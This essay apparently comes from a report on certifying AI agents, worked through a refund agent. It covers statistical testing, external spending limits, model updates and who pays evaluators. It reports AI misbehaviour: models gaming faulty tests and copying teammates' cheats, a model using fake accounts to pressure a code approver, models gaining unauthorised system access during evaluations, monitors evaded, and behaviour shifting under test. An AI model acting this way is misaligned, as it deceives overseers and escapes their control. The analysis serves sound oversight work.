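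Vendors could also exploit chance. An agent that fails on average once in 10,000 actions has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. If its vendor could repeat the whole test 20 times in private and submit the best result, the chance of at least one clean run would be 64%. Common Criteria vendors could fix their products and try again without the public seeing a failure. A scheme that relied on a statistical test would have to count every attempt, including the failed ones.

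### Attackers, and models that recognise tests

The bound applies only if future requests resemble the trials, and fraudsters don't choose their messages at random. Suppose one complaint in 100,000 contains a phrase that makes the agent pay any claim. A laboratory that drew 30,000 complaints at random would miss the phrase about 74% of the time. A fraudster who found it could use it in every message, and 200 claims of $200 would reach the shop's daily cap.

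Smart card evaluators avoid this problem by rating the difficulty of the best attack they can find, instead of estimating how often a card fails. A certifier of agents could similarly report what its testers tried and for how long. The rating would probably be less reassuring, though, because copying an attack on an agent may only require pasting a sentence, without the laser and months of practice that copying an attack on a chip may take.

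Some models may also behave differently when a situation looks like a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. An agent that refused false claims only in situations that looked like tests could pass all 30,000 trials, and the shop wouldn't learn from the result how the agent treats real customers.

It is hard to tell whether this is happening. After the AISI incident, Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Either better training or awareness of being evaluated could explain the improvement. If a model's developer and a government institute can't settle the question, a commercial laboratory with two weeks probably won't either.

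METR's review of Anthropic's own safety case shows the same difficulty. In August 2026, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model acting on aims its developers didn't intend, and concluded that the risk was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this assessment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

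METR's review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. They were also assessing the risk of catastrophes, not everyday errors such as mistaken refunds. But their reasoning applies to ordinary certificates too. If a certifier trusts an agent mainly because it isn't capable enough to get round its restrictions, that trust should shrink when the vendor installs a better model.

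Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but she finds it hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them. She thinks outside evaluators are valuable, but worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it.

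Certifying an agent to handle refunds requires much less than that science would have to provide. The laboratory could replay real complaints, and the shop could mix test claims with real ones, so the model would have few clues that it was being tested. The shop could easily reverse mistaken payments to test cards. A model's ability to recognize tests is therefore a smaller problem for the refund agent than for a model that might one day sabotage its developer's research.

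Realistic tests are more dangerous for agents with wider powers. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, which was then its standard practice for cybersecurity tests but no longer is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. They may have acted more aggressively because they had reason to think they were in a simulation. Recognising a test could therefore make an agent look worse than it is, as well as better.

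### Testing the limit instead of the model

The shop can avoid many of these problems by enforcing its limits outside the model, as the mechanical limiter on an infusion pump does. For example, the payment tool could reject any unapproved refund above $200. The laboratory could then test the limit without the model, by sending requests straight to the tool. Most of the correct results are known in advance, as they are for a cryptographic module.

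| Request sent to the payment tool | Correct result |
|---|---|
| $200.00 without approval | Pay |
| $200.01 without approval | Reject |
| $350 with an approval for that order and amount | Pay |
| The same approval a second time | Reject |
| $350 with an approval for a different order | Reject |
| Two requests for $200 at the same moment, with $200 left under the daily cap | Pay one and reject the other |

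Two laboratories that run these tests should get the same results. The tests also force the vendor to define the limit precisely. If a customer asks for two refunds of $150 on the same order, the vendor has to decide whether the $200 limit applies to each refund or to the whole order.

Leaving out the model makes the evidence stronger, because the laboratory can assume the worst case, in which the model sends any request a fraudster wants. The tool always rejects $200.01, so for this claim it does not matter that the model's answers vary, that a strange phrase might fool it or that it might detect a test.

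This works only if the tool is the sole route to the money. A cryptographic module has a declared boundary, and the refund limit needs one too, enclosing the payment tool, the record of approvals and the password for the payment system. An agent that could run its own code and read that password could pay refunds without using the tool. The laboratory therefore has to examine the system as the shop has installed it. The models that broke into real systems had been told they had no internet access, but the network connection was open.

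Such a mistake can also be hard to notice afterwards. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later discovered that the search had missed some transcripts of runs with internet access, and a fourth incident was among them. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. Testing the connection before the evaluations began would have been much easier.

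A limit also differs from a monitor, which watches an agent and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. A monitor has to recognise bad behaviour that may be disguised, while a spending cap only has to compare the amount spent with the amount allowed. A METR researcher tested Anthropic's monitors from inside the company by playing the part of a misbehaving model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, although monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

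Known-answer tests also miss some flaws. The modules in the DUHK attack gave correct outputs even though every copy of a product used the same key. Similarly, a refund tool could pass every test in the table and still store its password where the agent can find it. Somebody would have to read the code to catch that, which is why the sample certificate puts the limits at level 3.

### Approvers and permitted harm

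The laboratory can prove that the payment tool waits for approval before issuing a large refund, but it cannot prove that anyone will read the request.

A stricter limit can even make careful reading less likely. Suppose 50 refund requests a day exceed the $200 limit. An employee who spends two minutes on each will finish in an hour and 40 minutes. If the shop cautiously lowers the limit to $20 and 700 requests a day now need approval, the same employee, working eight hours without a break, has about 40 seconds for each. Large refunds would then get less attention than before, even though the certificate would list a stricter limit.

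The certifier could test the approvers by placing false claims in their queue. If they rejected all of 100 such claims, the 3/n rule would put their failure rate below 3%, at least for similar claims on similar days. But the result would apply to that shop's staff, who may leave or get busier, and the vendor could hardly promise the same performance at another shop. The vendor can make careful approval easier by showing approvers the original complaint and order instead of the agent's summary.

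An agent may also try to influence the person who approves its actions. XenoSpectrum reports that in the AISI test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code. This happened in a hacking exercise with Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off, so it is weak evidence about customer service, but it is still a reason to treat an approver as a possible target. The refund agent's new email tool could let it write to the employee who approves large refunds.

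Some harm is also possible within the limits. The fraudster with the magic phrase can take $40,000 a day in permitted refunds of $200 each. An agent that rejects every valid claim harms the shop's customers without spending any money. Similarly, the infusion pump's limiter couldn't stop the software from halting the drug.

Shajari explains that companies tolerate giving human staff broad permissions because professional duty, supervision and fear of punishment make this safer. An employee may have the technical ability and formal permission to do something, yet hold back because it seems wrong in the circumstances or might get them fired. Most of these pressures don't affect software, so an agent given the same permissions has more freedom in practice than the employee. Shajari also warns that a written policy doesn't guarantee protection if nobody can reliably observe or enforce what it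 requires. A rule such as "treat customers fairly" is mostly unenforceable, unlike "never refund more than $200".

A certifier should therefore put most weight on external limits, but describe them as limits on loss. These limits can also make modest statistical evidence good enough. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the shop still can't exclude a failure rate just under 1 in 1,000, or about one mistaken refund a day. If each refund is capped at $200, the shop may decide that further testing would cost more than the mistakes. Without the cap, a single mistake could cost thousands of dollars, and the same 3,000 trials would look inadequate.

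### Agents that copied an accepted cheat

A certificate for one agent doesn't cover a team of agents. In the Minerva case, a smart card built on a certified library was still vulnerable. An agent's behaviour can also change when it sees another agent's work.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Vaid fixed the design and analysis of each experiment in advance. The experiments used six commercial models, five from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, but about four-fifths of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

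Each agent received a programming problem whose test file contained one wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed. Agents had instructions not to modify or bypass the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could either report the fault or submit a correct program that failed. A cheating agent might write a program that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer. Getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading is called reward hacking.

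Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds and gave them a shared record of their teammates' programs. An automatic check labelled programs that passed the tests "accepted" and all others "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison exaggerates the effect of the teammate. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When he gave the sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. So whether an agent cheated when alone depended heavily on one line of its instructions, which should worry a certifier almost as much as the effect of teammates.

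Vaid separated the two effects by planting cheats in the record and changing one thing at a time. Adding one accepted cheat to a record that had none raised the rate of cheating from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra and from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1.

Rejecting the cheat helped, but many agents still cheated. In one experiment, a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated anyway. Agents seem to have learned from the record how to pass the test, as well as that cheating was allowed, since no correct program could pass and the cheat did.

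The habit could also carry over to a new task. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the second problem's record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32% respectively, so starting a new conversation removed most of the effect.

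Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest work of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the overall rate rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Where they posted warnings that the test was faulty, the rate ended at 12%. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the behaviour doesn't always spread.

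One model, Claude Opus 5.5, resisted completely and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, because another 2026 study found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The experiments used only programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. A refund agent, by contrast, usually has an honest way to do its job. But agents also cheat on problems that can be solved. METR found that agents routinely overreached or deceived on hard tasks, and Forkast reports that at least 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating.

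The shop could create similar conditions without meaning to. Suppose it adds a second agent to handle returns, and both agents read the same log. The returns agent is supposed to ask for a photograph of damaged goods, but it skips this step once, the refund goes through and the case appears in the log as "completed". After reading the log, the refund agent may treat skipping the photograph as acceptable, although it always asked for one when the laboratory tested it alone.

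External limits work for a team of agents only if the shop sets them for the whole team. Five certified agents that can each pay out $40,000 a day could together lose $200,000 in a day. Three of them could each refund $200 on the same order, for a total of $600 without approval. The daily cap has to apply to the shop's account, and the refund cap to the order, whichever agent makes the request.

Testing every team would be impractical. Ten certified agents can form 1,013 different teams of two or more, and each change to a model or a tool would create more combinations to test. Requiring a new certificate for each team would remove much of the benefit of certifying individual agents.

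A standard test would add one set of trials per agent, instead of one per team. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see other agents' graded work, and a laboratory could do this by planting an accepted violation in the record that an agent reads. He also suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that warnings from honest agents arrive before the acceptance. The order matters because, after a warning, 82% of agents still cheated if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

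The sample certificate therefore needs an eighth item listing the other agents whose work the refund agent can read. The entry could be "None", in which case the certificate would stop applying when the shop connected the common log.

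## Do the lessons about updates carry over?

Under the older schemes, certifiers could usually tell when a product had changed because its maker had released a new version. But an agent can change without a new release. For example, connecting the refund agent to a shared log would change what it reads, and perhaps how it behaves, without changing its code.

### What can change in a deployed agent

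Shajari says that an agent's model, instructions, tools, memory and learned skills may change, as may the software that runs it. The table has a similar list for the shop and adds the services and people around the agent.

| What changes | Who controls it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The AI company decides when to retire it; the vendor usually picks the version | A newer model is more generous about what counts as "damaged" |
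| Safeguards around the model | The AI company | A filter starts blocking some complaints |
| Instructions | The vendor, and the shop if it can add its own | A manager adds "keep loyal customers happy" |
| Tools and limits | The vendor and the shop | The agent gains an email tool |
| Memory and learned skills | The agent builds them up; the vendor decides what it may keep | It remembers a case that went through without a photograph |
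| Connected services | The companies that run them | The payment company changes how it splits orders |
| Users | Nobody | Fraudsters share a phrase that works |

An agent's vendor would hold the certificate but fully controls hardly any of these, whereas the maker of a cryptographic module decides almost every change inside the module's boundary.

Memory is the most awkward item for a certifier. Shajari describes agents that rewrite their own instructions, memory and skills as they work, and argues that permission granted before such learning shouldn't automatically continue after it. Applied strictly, that rule could end a refund agent's certificate after one day of handling complaints, because its memory would have changed. The vendor could avoid the problem by clearing the agent's memory after each case, since it has little need to remember one customer while serving the next.

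### When the vendor has changed nothing

Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* reports that Microsoft, which runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, scheduled automatic upgrades of standard GPT-4o deployments from 9 March 2026, three weeks before retiring the model. Agents on those deployments were due to receive a new model even if their developers did nothing. A vendor that missed the notice would have been selling an agent that ran on a model its laboratory had never tested.

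Anthropic handles retirement differently. Requests to a retired model fail, according to its *Model deprecations*. Make, which sells automation software, warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that their workflows would stop working when Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were retired. A certifier should prefer this approach because an agent that stops can't act outside its certificate, although the shop's customers would still be waiting for their refunds.

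The vendor can protect itself by naming a dated version of the model. OpenAI also offers short aliases, and developers can't always tell which model an alias will refer to later. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether the alias "gpt-5-mini" would keep working after the dated version was shut down, and which model it would then point to. A certificate that gave only the alias would leave the same uncertainty about which model it covered.

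Even a fixed version can behave differently when the AI company changes the safeguards around it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the company changed an earlier model's biology safeguards after release to reduce false alarms. That model was Fable 5. With Fable 5.2, many flagged queries go to less capable models, though developers building on the model have to set this up themselves. A refund agent would seldom trigger a biology filter, but a pharmacy's agent might, and its answer could then come from a model the laboratory hadn't examined, so the certificate should name these fallback models too.

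### How much of a model's life a certificate covers

Suppose a laboratory starts work on the day a version comes out and takes a time T, and customers use the version for a time L. The share of the version's life under certificate is

coverage = 1 − T/L, or zero if T is longer than L.

| Product | Evaluation (T) | Life (L) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional product | 12 months | 18 months | 33% |
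| Model replaced after three months | 12 months | 3 months | 0% |
| Model replaced after three months | 2 weeks | 13 weeks | 85% |
| Model kept until its retirement | 12 months | 14 months | 14% |
| Model kept until its retirement | 2 weeks | 61 weeks | 97% |

Three months is a realistic interval between models, though in some families the interval is shorter. Anthropic promises in its list to keep each current model until at least a certain date, apparently one year after its release, so the release dates can be worked out from the list. The dates for OpenAI's cybersecurity models come from OpenAI's *Changelog*.

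| Model family | Releases in 2026 | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 5 February, 16 April, 28 May, 24 July, 22 September | 70, 42, 57, 60 |
| Claude Sonnet | 17 February, 30 June, 28 September | 133, 90 |
| Claude Fable | 9 June, 1 September, 9 November | 84, 69 |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity models | 7 August, 5 November | 90 |

A vendor that adopted every new Opus model would change models about every eight weeks. If each evaluation took two weeks, the certificate would cover the remaining three-quarters or so of the model's time in use.

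But vendors don't have to adopt each release. Claude Opus 4.1 stayed available for about a year and Sonnet 4.5 for 14 months, and OpenAI planned to keep the August 2025 version of GPT-5 for 16 months. A vendor that stays with one model avoids most of the retesting but gives up any improvement in how well newer models resist manipulation.

The vendor eventually has to move to a newer model, because the old one will be retired. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. It announced the retirement of Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026, and the replacement it recommends, Sonnet 5.5, had apparently come out only two days before. Sixty days is enough time for a two-week evaluation, but not for one as long as a FIPS validation.

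T also includes time spent waiting. If an agent waits three months for a two-week test, a model replaced every three months gets no coverage. A laboratory with early access to a model could start sooner. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI would give GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first and to other customers some days later.

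Two weeks is also a short time to gather evidence. Checking 30,000 trials by hand would take 13 people two weeks of full-time work, and they would have to repeat the work for the next model.

### Three rules for the refund agent

A FIPS certificate covers one exact version, the Common Criteria countries separate minor changes from major ones, and the FDA can approve a range of changes in advance. Each rule would leave different gaps if a certifier applied it to the refund agent.

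| Rule | Changes that would pass unexamined | Security fixes that would wait |
|---|---|---|
| Certify one exact version | Anything outside the recorded version, such as altered safeguards at the AI company | Nearly all, even one added line that warns the agent about a known scam |
| Separate minor and major changes | Whatever the vendor can describe as minor, such as reworded instructions | Those that count as major, such as a move to a model that resists manipulation better |
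| Approve a range in advance | Changes that pass the agreed tests but make the agent worse at something the tests leave out | Those outside the range, such as a new tool for checking a customer's identity |

The exact-version rule would be expensive if somebody found a phrase that made the agent pay any claim. The vendor might write a fix in an hour. If the shop had to wait two weeks for the laboratory and kept the unrepaired agent running, fraudsters could take up to $40,000 a day, or $560,000 in total. The shop would do better to install the fix and lose the certificate. OpenSSL's users faced the same choice between a fix and a certificate in 2007.

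Sorting changes into minor and major avoids some of this delay, but it's hard to do for instructions written in ordinary language. In Vaid's experiments, adding one sentence made agents working alone cheat far more often, and a vendor could in good faith have called that a minor edit. Shajari's design offers a better basis for sorting, because it records in advance which evidence depends on which part of the system. If those records are correct, a new model would require new tests of how the agent judges claims, but the tests of the payment tool would remain valid.

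Approving a range of changes in advance suits the model best. The certificate could let the vendor change the model or the instructions if the new version passes every payment-tool test and makes no wrong payment in 3,000 replayed complaints. The laboratory would count every attempt, include hostile complaints and keep some complaints secret so that the vendor couldn't tune the agent to them. The vendor could then switch models within days.

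The tests can miss problems in cases they leave out. If the replayed complaints were all in English, a new model could handle Spanish ones worse than the old one did and still pass. The spending caps make that tolerable for a shop. A pharmacy would need far more trials, and might reasonably insist that the laboratory look at each new model.

Different parts of the agent can have different rules. The payment tool is small, seldom changes and has tests that run in minutes, so certifying its exact version would cost little. The model and the instructions could change within an approved range. The laboratory would have to review a new tool or a higher limit, because either one expands what the agent is allowed to do. The shop could lower a limit without asking, provided it has enough staff to read the extra requests that would result.

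### California narrows a permission

California's rules for driverless cars already require new approval for wider permission. A deployment permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) resembles an autonomy certificate in that it sets out where and when a manufacturer's cars may drive without a person. Under DMV rules adopted in April 2026, a manufacturer needs approval before making any of seven changes, including driving in a new area or on a new type of road, changing the hours of operation, and raising the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. The law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), says such changes can also require more test mileage and an updated safety case.

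Software updates are not among the seven, and the manufacturer has to promise them at least once a year, or as often as safety requires. It can therefore send a repair to the cars without waiting for a new permit, but it can also send an update that makes them drive worse on roads they already use.

The rules also let the DMV take back part of a permission. It can reduce the number of cars, exclude certain areas or types of road, shorten operating hours, or require a test driver in the vehicle. In November 2026 it used this power against Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company.

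On 18 May, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones, and the company paused its freeway rides that month. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the rides' return in late July. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

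The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a DMV spokesperson, who called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the new incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions.

The cars kept their permission to drive on city streets. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo continued to test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. It also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. In effect, Waymo's cars now had a lower autonomy level on freeways than on city streets.

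That was a sensible response to the evidence. Waymo claims 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over its driverless miles, but even if this is right, the cars can still be dangerous to people repairing a freeway. Withdrawing the whole permit would have stopped a service with a good average record because of a fault in one setting. A regulator with no smaller penalty available might have hesitated for longer than six days.

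The case is less encouraging about how a company regains permission. Waymo's cars returned to the freeways after the first corrections, and much the same thing happened again. The DMV now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. A certifier should ask an agent's vendor for the same kind of proof, with new tests of the situation in which the agent failed, rather than accept a description of the repair.

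The shop could narrow its own agent's permission in a similar way. If the agent kept paying false claims about damaged goods, the shop could require approval for damage claims and still let the agent refund customers for parcels that never arrived.

### Between one evaluation and the next

An expiry date limits how long an outdated certificate can mislead a buyer. FIPS 140 certificates usually last five years, which would be far too long for an agent whose model may be retired after one. A better expiry date would be the earliest day the AI company might retire the model. For an agent built on Claude Fable 5.2, that is 9 November 2027. But an expiry date doesn't help if the vendor adds a tool a week after certification. California doesn't rely on expiry dates for cars in commercial service. Its testing permits last two years, as California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains, but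 a deployment permit lasts until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the manufacturer gives it up.

A certificate that lapses automatically responds faster to changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends that findings state their assumptions and lapse when an important assumption no longer holds. The refund agent's software could compare its model, tools and limits with the certificate every time it starts, and not run unsupervised if they differ. This check would miss new safeguards if the model's name stayed the same. It could also be too strict. If correcting a spelling mistake cancelled the certificate, the vendor would leave the mistake in, and shops would soon ignore lapses.

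Monitoring can catch an unannounced change, but it may take days. Suppose a hidden update raises the rate of wrong payments from one in 1,000 requests to one in 100. An employee who checks 50 random cases a day would need six days to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. By then, the agent would have handled 6,000 requests and made about 60 wrong payments, at a cost of up to $12,000.

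Retesting every three months would be much slower. A change made at a random time would go untested for six and a half weeks on average, by which time the same fault could have cost up to $91,000. But testers can try attacks that haven't yet appeared in the shop's complaints. AIUC-1 already requires tests this often.

Monitoring and retesting therefore find different faults, and the shop needs both. It also needs to retest whenever the model changes. The Opus releases of 2026 came every 57 days on average, so a quarterly test would regularly miss one. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar mix for AI companies, with deep reviews of things that change slowly, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

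### Who could lower the agent's level

The public can see when a robotaxi drives badly. A driver filmed the Waymo car on Interstate 280, and the video was popular on social media, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. Companies must also report collisions and system failures.

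Each party sees only part of a wrong refund. The payment company can see the amount but doesn't know whether the customer deserved it. The AI company may see the complaint and the model's answer, but not the shop's approval rules. The certifier sees nothing between tests unless somebody sends it the records. Customers will complain when the agent wrongly refuses them a refund, but few will report that they received too much. The shop is best placed to notice the mistake, as long as somebody there compares the refunds with the original claims.

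The shop can also act fastest, by setting the payment tool to let the agent refund at most $0 without approval. The agent could still read complaints and recommend refunds, but a person would have to approve every refund. If the shop did nothing, the payment company could impose the same limit.

A certifier has less power, because withdrawing a certificate doesn't by itself stop the software. The certifier would have more power if the payment tool checked the certificate's status every hour and dropped the limit to $0 when the certificate was suspended. The tool would also have to reject payments already queued, as Shajari's prototype does with orders approved under an earlier limit. A fault in the certifier's computers could then halt automatic refunds at every shop that used the agent.

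The lower level also needs people. If they spent two minutes on each of the 1,000 daily requests, the shop would need 33 hours of staff time a day, or more than four full-time employees. Waymo could still put trained specialists behind the wheel, but a shop that had dismissed its refund staff after buying the agent would have to either leave a faulty agent in charge or stop paying refunds. A certifier should therefore ask who would take over before it certifies the higher level.

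## Do the lessons about price and independence carry over?

An agent's vendor may have to pay for evaluations far more often than the maker of a firewall or a smartcard did. A vendor that changes its agent's model every three months needs four evaluations a year. Checking 30,000 trials by hand takes about 1,000 hours, which at an assumed $100 an hour comes to $100,000 per evaluation, or $400,000 a year. A vendor whose refund agent serves 1,000 shops could recover that by charging each shop $400 a year, but a vendor with 20 shops would have to charge each one $20,000.

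The small vendor could reduce the bill by relying on external limits. If refunds were capped at $200, its customers might accept 3,000 trials, and the charge would fall to $2,000 per shop. But the larger vendor could do the same and charge $40 per shop. Any fixed price per evaluation favours large vendors, as the six-figure fees for EAL4 did.

### Four possible payers

The vendor doesn't have to be the one that pays the laboratory.

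| Who pays | Pressure on the laboratory | Small vendors | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor | To pass the agent, or lose the next contract | A fixed fee weighs most on them | Short at the laboratory, but long if a small public body reviews every report, as with FIPS 140 |
| The buyer or its insurer | To find faults that would cost the payer money | No fee, but perhaps no test either if few shops use the agent | Short for popular agents |
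| All vendors, through a levy on sales | Little, if the scheme assigns the laboratory | A small payment | Long, if each extra evaluation is free |
| The government | To find faults, if the government will use the agent itself | No fee | Two or three years under the Orange Book |

Laboratories have been most lenient when the vendor pays them, and they would have more scope for leniency with agents than they had with firewalls. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 test refunds are doubtful, such as payments for a scratch that may have been there before delivery. A strict laboratory would count all 30 as failures, a rate of 1%, while a lenient one would accept them and report no failures. Nobody could easily show that the lenient laboratory had broken a rule.

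A shop that paid for the test itself would want an accurate result. But the test would cost thousands of dollars, and every other customer of the vendor could use the result for free, so most shops would wait for somebody else to pay. An insurer that covers hundreds of shops has a better reason to pay, as did the insurers behind the burglar alarm tests that Anderson described. However, the insurer has an interest only in the losses it has to reimburse, and it usually loses nothing when the agent rejects a valid claim from a shop's customer.

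Some of the best evidence on changing who pays the auditor comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

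The experiment changed several things at once, so the payment alone may not explain the result. Rechecking a chimney is also easier than rechecking a judgement about a scratched kettle. Still, the experiment supports a levy more directly than the three older regimes do, since none of them tried one.

A levy could bring back the queue. Suppose vendors pay nothing extra for each evaluation and request 50 a month, but the laboratories can finish only 40. After a year, 120 agents would be waiting, and a new applicant would wait three months. A vendor that replaces its model every quarter would have replaced the one it submitted by then. A modest charge per application would discourage frivolous requests. Payment companies may be better placed than governments to collect the levy, because they already take a fee on each transaction and can refuse to connect an uncertified agent.

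NIAP and the CMVP were short of staff even for reviewing laboratories' evaluations. A small government team would probably do more good by rechecking a sample of that work than by doing the evaluations itself.

### AIUC as author, certifier and insurer

AIUC already combines several of these roles. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. The vendor chooses which accredited auditor collects the evidence. The article also cites the critic Zack Korman, who argues that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step.

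Zeltser draws a comparison with credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued debt paid the agencies to rate it, which contributed to inflated ratings. AIUC similarly has a reason to pass vendors, since a vendor that fails can't buy the insurance either.

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business pulls the other way, because losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly. That is a real difference from the rating agencies, which did not promise to repay investors when a highly rated bond failed. But the reply works only if AIUC insures the agents it certifies and keeps enough of the risk. Insurers often pass part of a risk on to other insurers. Leniency costs the certifier money when

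q × s × D > R.

R is what the certifier earns from passing one agent it should have failed, D is the extra insured loss expected from that agent, q is the chance that the vendor buys the certifier's insurance, and s is the share of the loss that the certifier keeps. In an invented example, R is $50,000, D is $400,000 and q is one half. If the certifier keeps half of each loss, a lenient pass costs it $100,000 on average, twice what it earns. If it keeps a tenth, the average cost falls to $20,000 and the lenient pass is profitable.

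The crisis of 2008 also shows a limit to the founders' argument. The insurer AIG had promised to cover losses on mortgage securities and needed a government rescue when many of those securities lost value at once. AIG had a strong financial reason to judge the risk correctly and still misjudged it. Losses on AI agents could also happen at the same time, since a phrase that fools one agent may fool every agent built on the same model.

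Insurance claims could eventually show whether certified agents cause fewer losses, but not soon. If 2% of uncertified agents caused an insured loss each year and certification halved that rate, a comparison would need about 2,300 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The two groups would also have to do similar work and come from similarly careful vendors, because careful vendors are probably more likely to seek certification.

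An outside retest would be quicker. A laboratory with no ties to AIUC could pick 50 certified agents at random, repeat the attacks on their tools and compare its results with AIUC's. AIUC could also publish the share of losses it bears itself, and how often it has refused a certificate to a vendor that wanted insurance. Without figures like these, a shop can reasonably treat the insurance as a point in AIUC's favour, but not as evidence that the tests were strict.

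### Evaluators inside Anthropic

A laboratory needs only the vendor's help to test the refund agent's payment tool. But the vendor can't tell the laboratory whether the AI company has changed a safeguard or whether the model recognises tests. Anthropic has recently let outside evaluators work inside the company, where they have a better chance of answering such questions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from the nonprofit METR would get employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. METR publishes its findings and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to redact material in agreed categories of sensitive information,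 and decides what falls into them.

Redactions can prevent other experts from examining the evidence behind an assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

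METR had negotiated one useful protection, the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Under the Common Criteria, the laboratory's full report stayed confidential, and buyers had no similar list of what the public version left out. A certifier of agents could publish a table like METR's at almost no cost.

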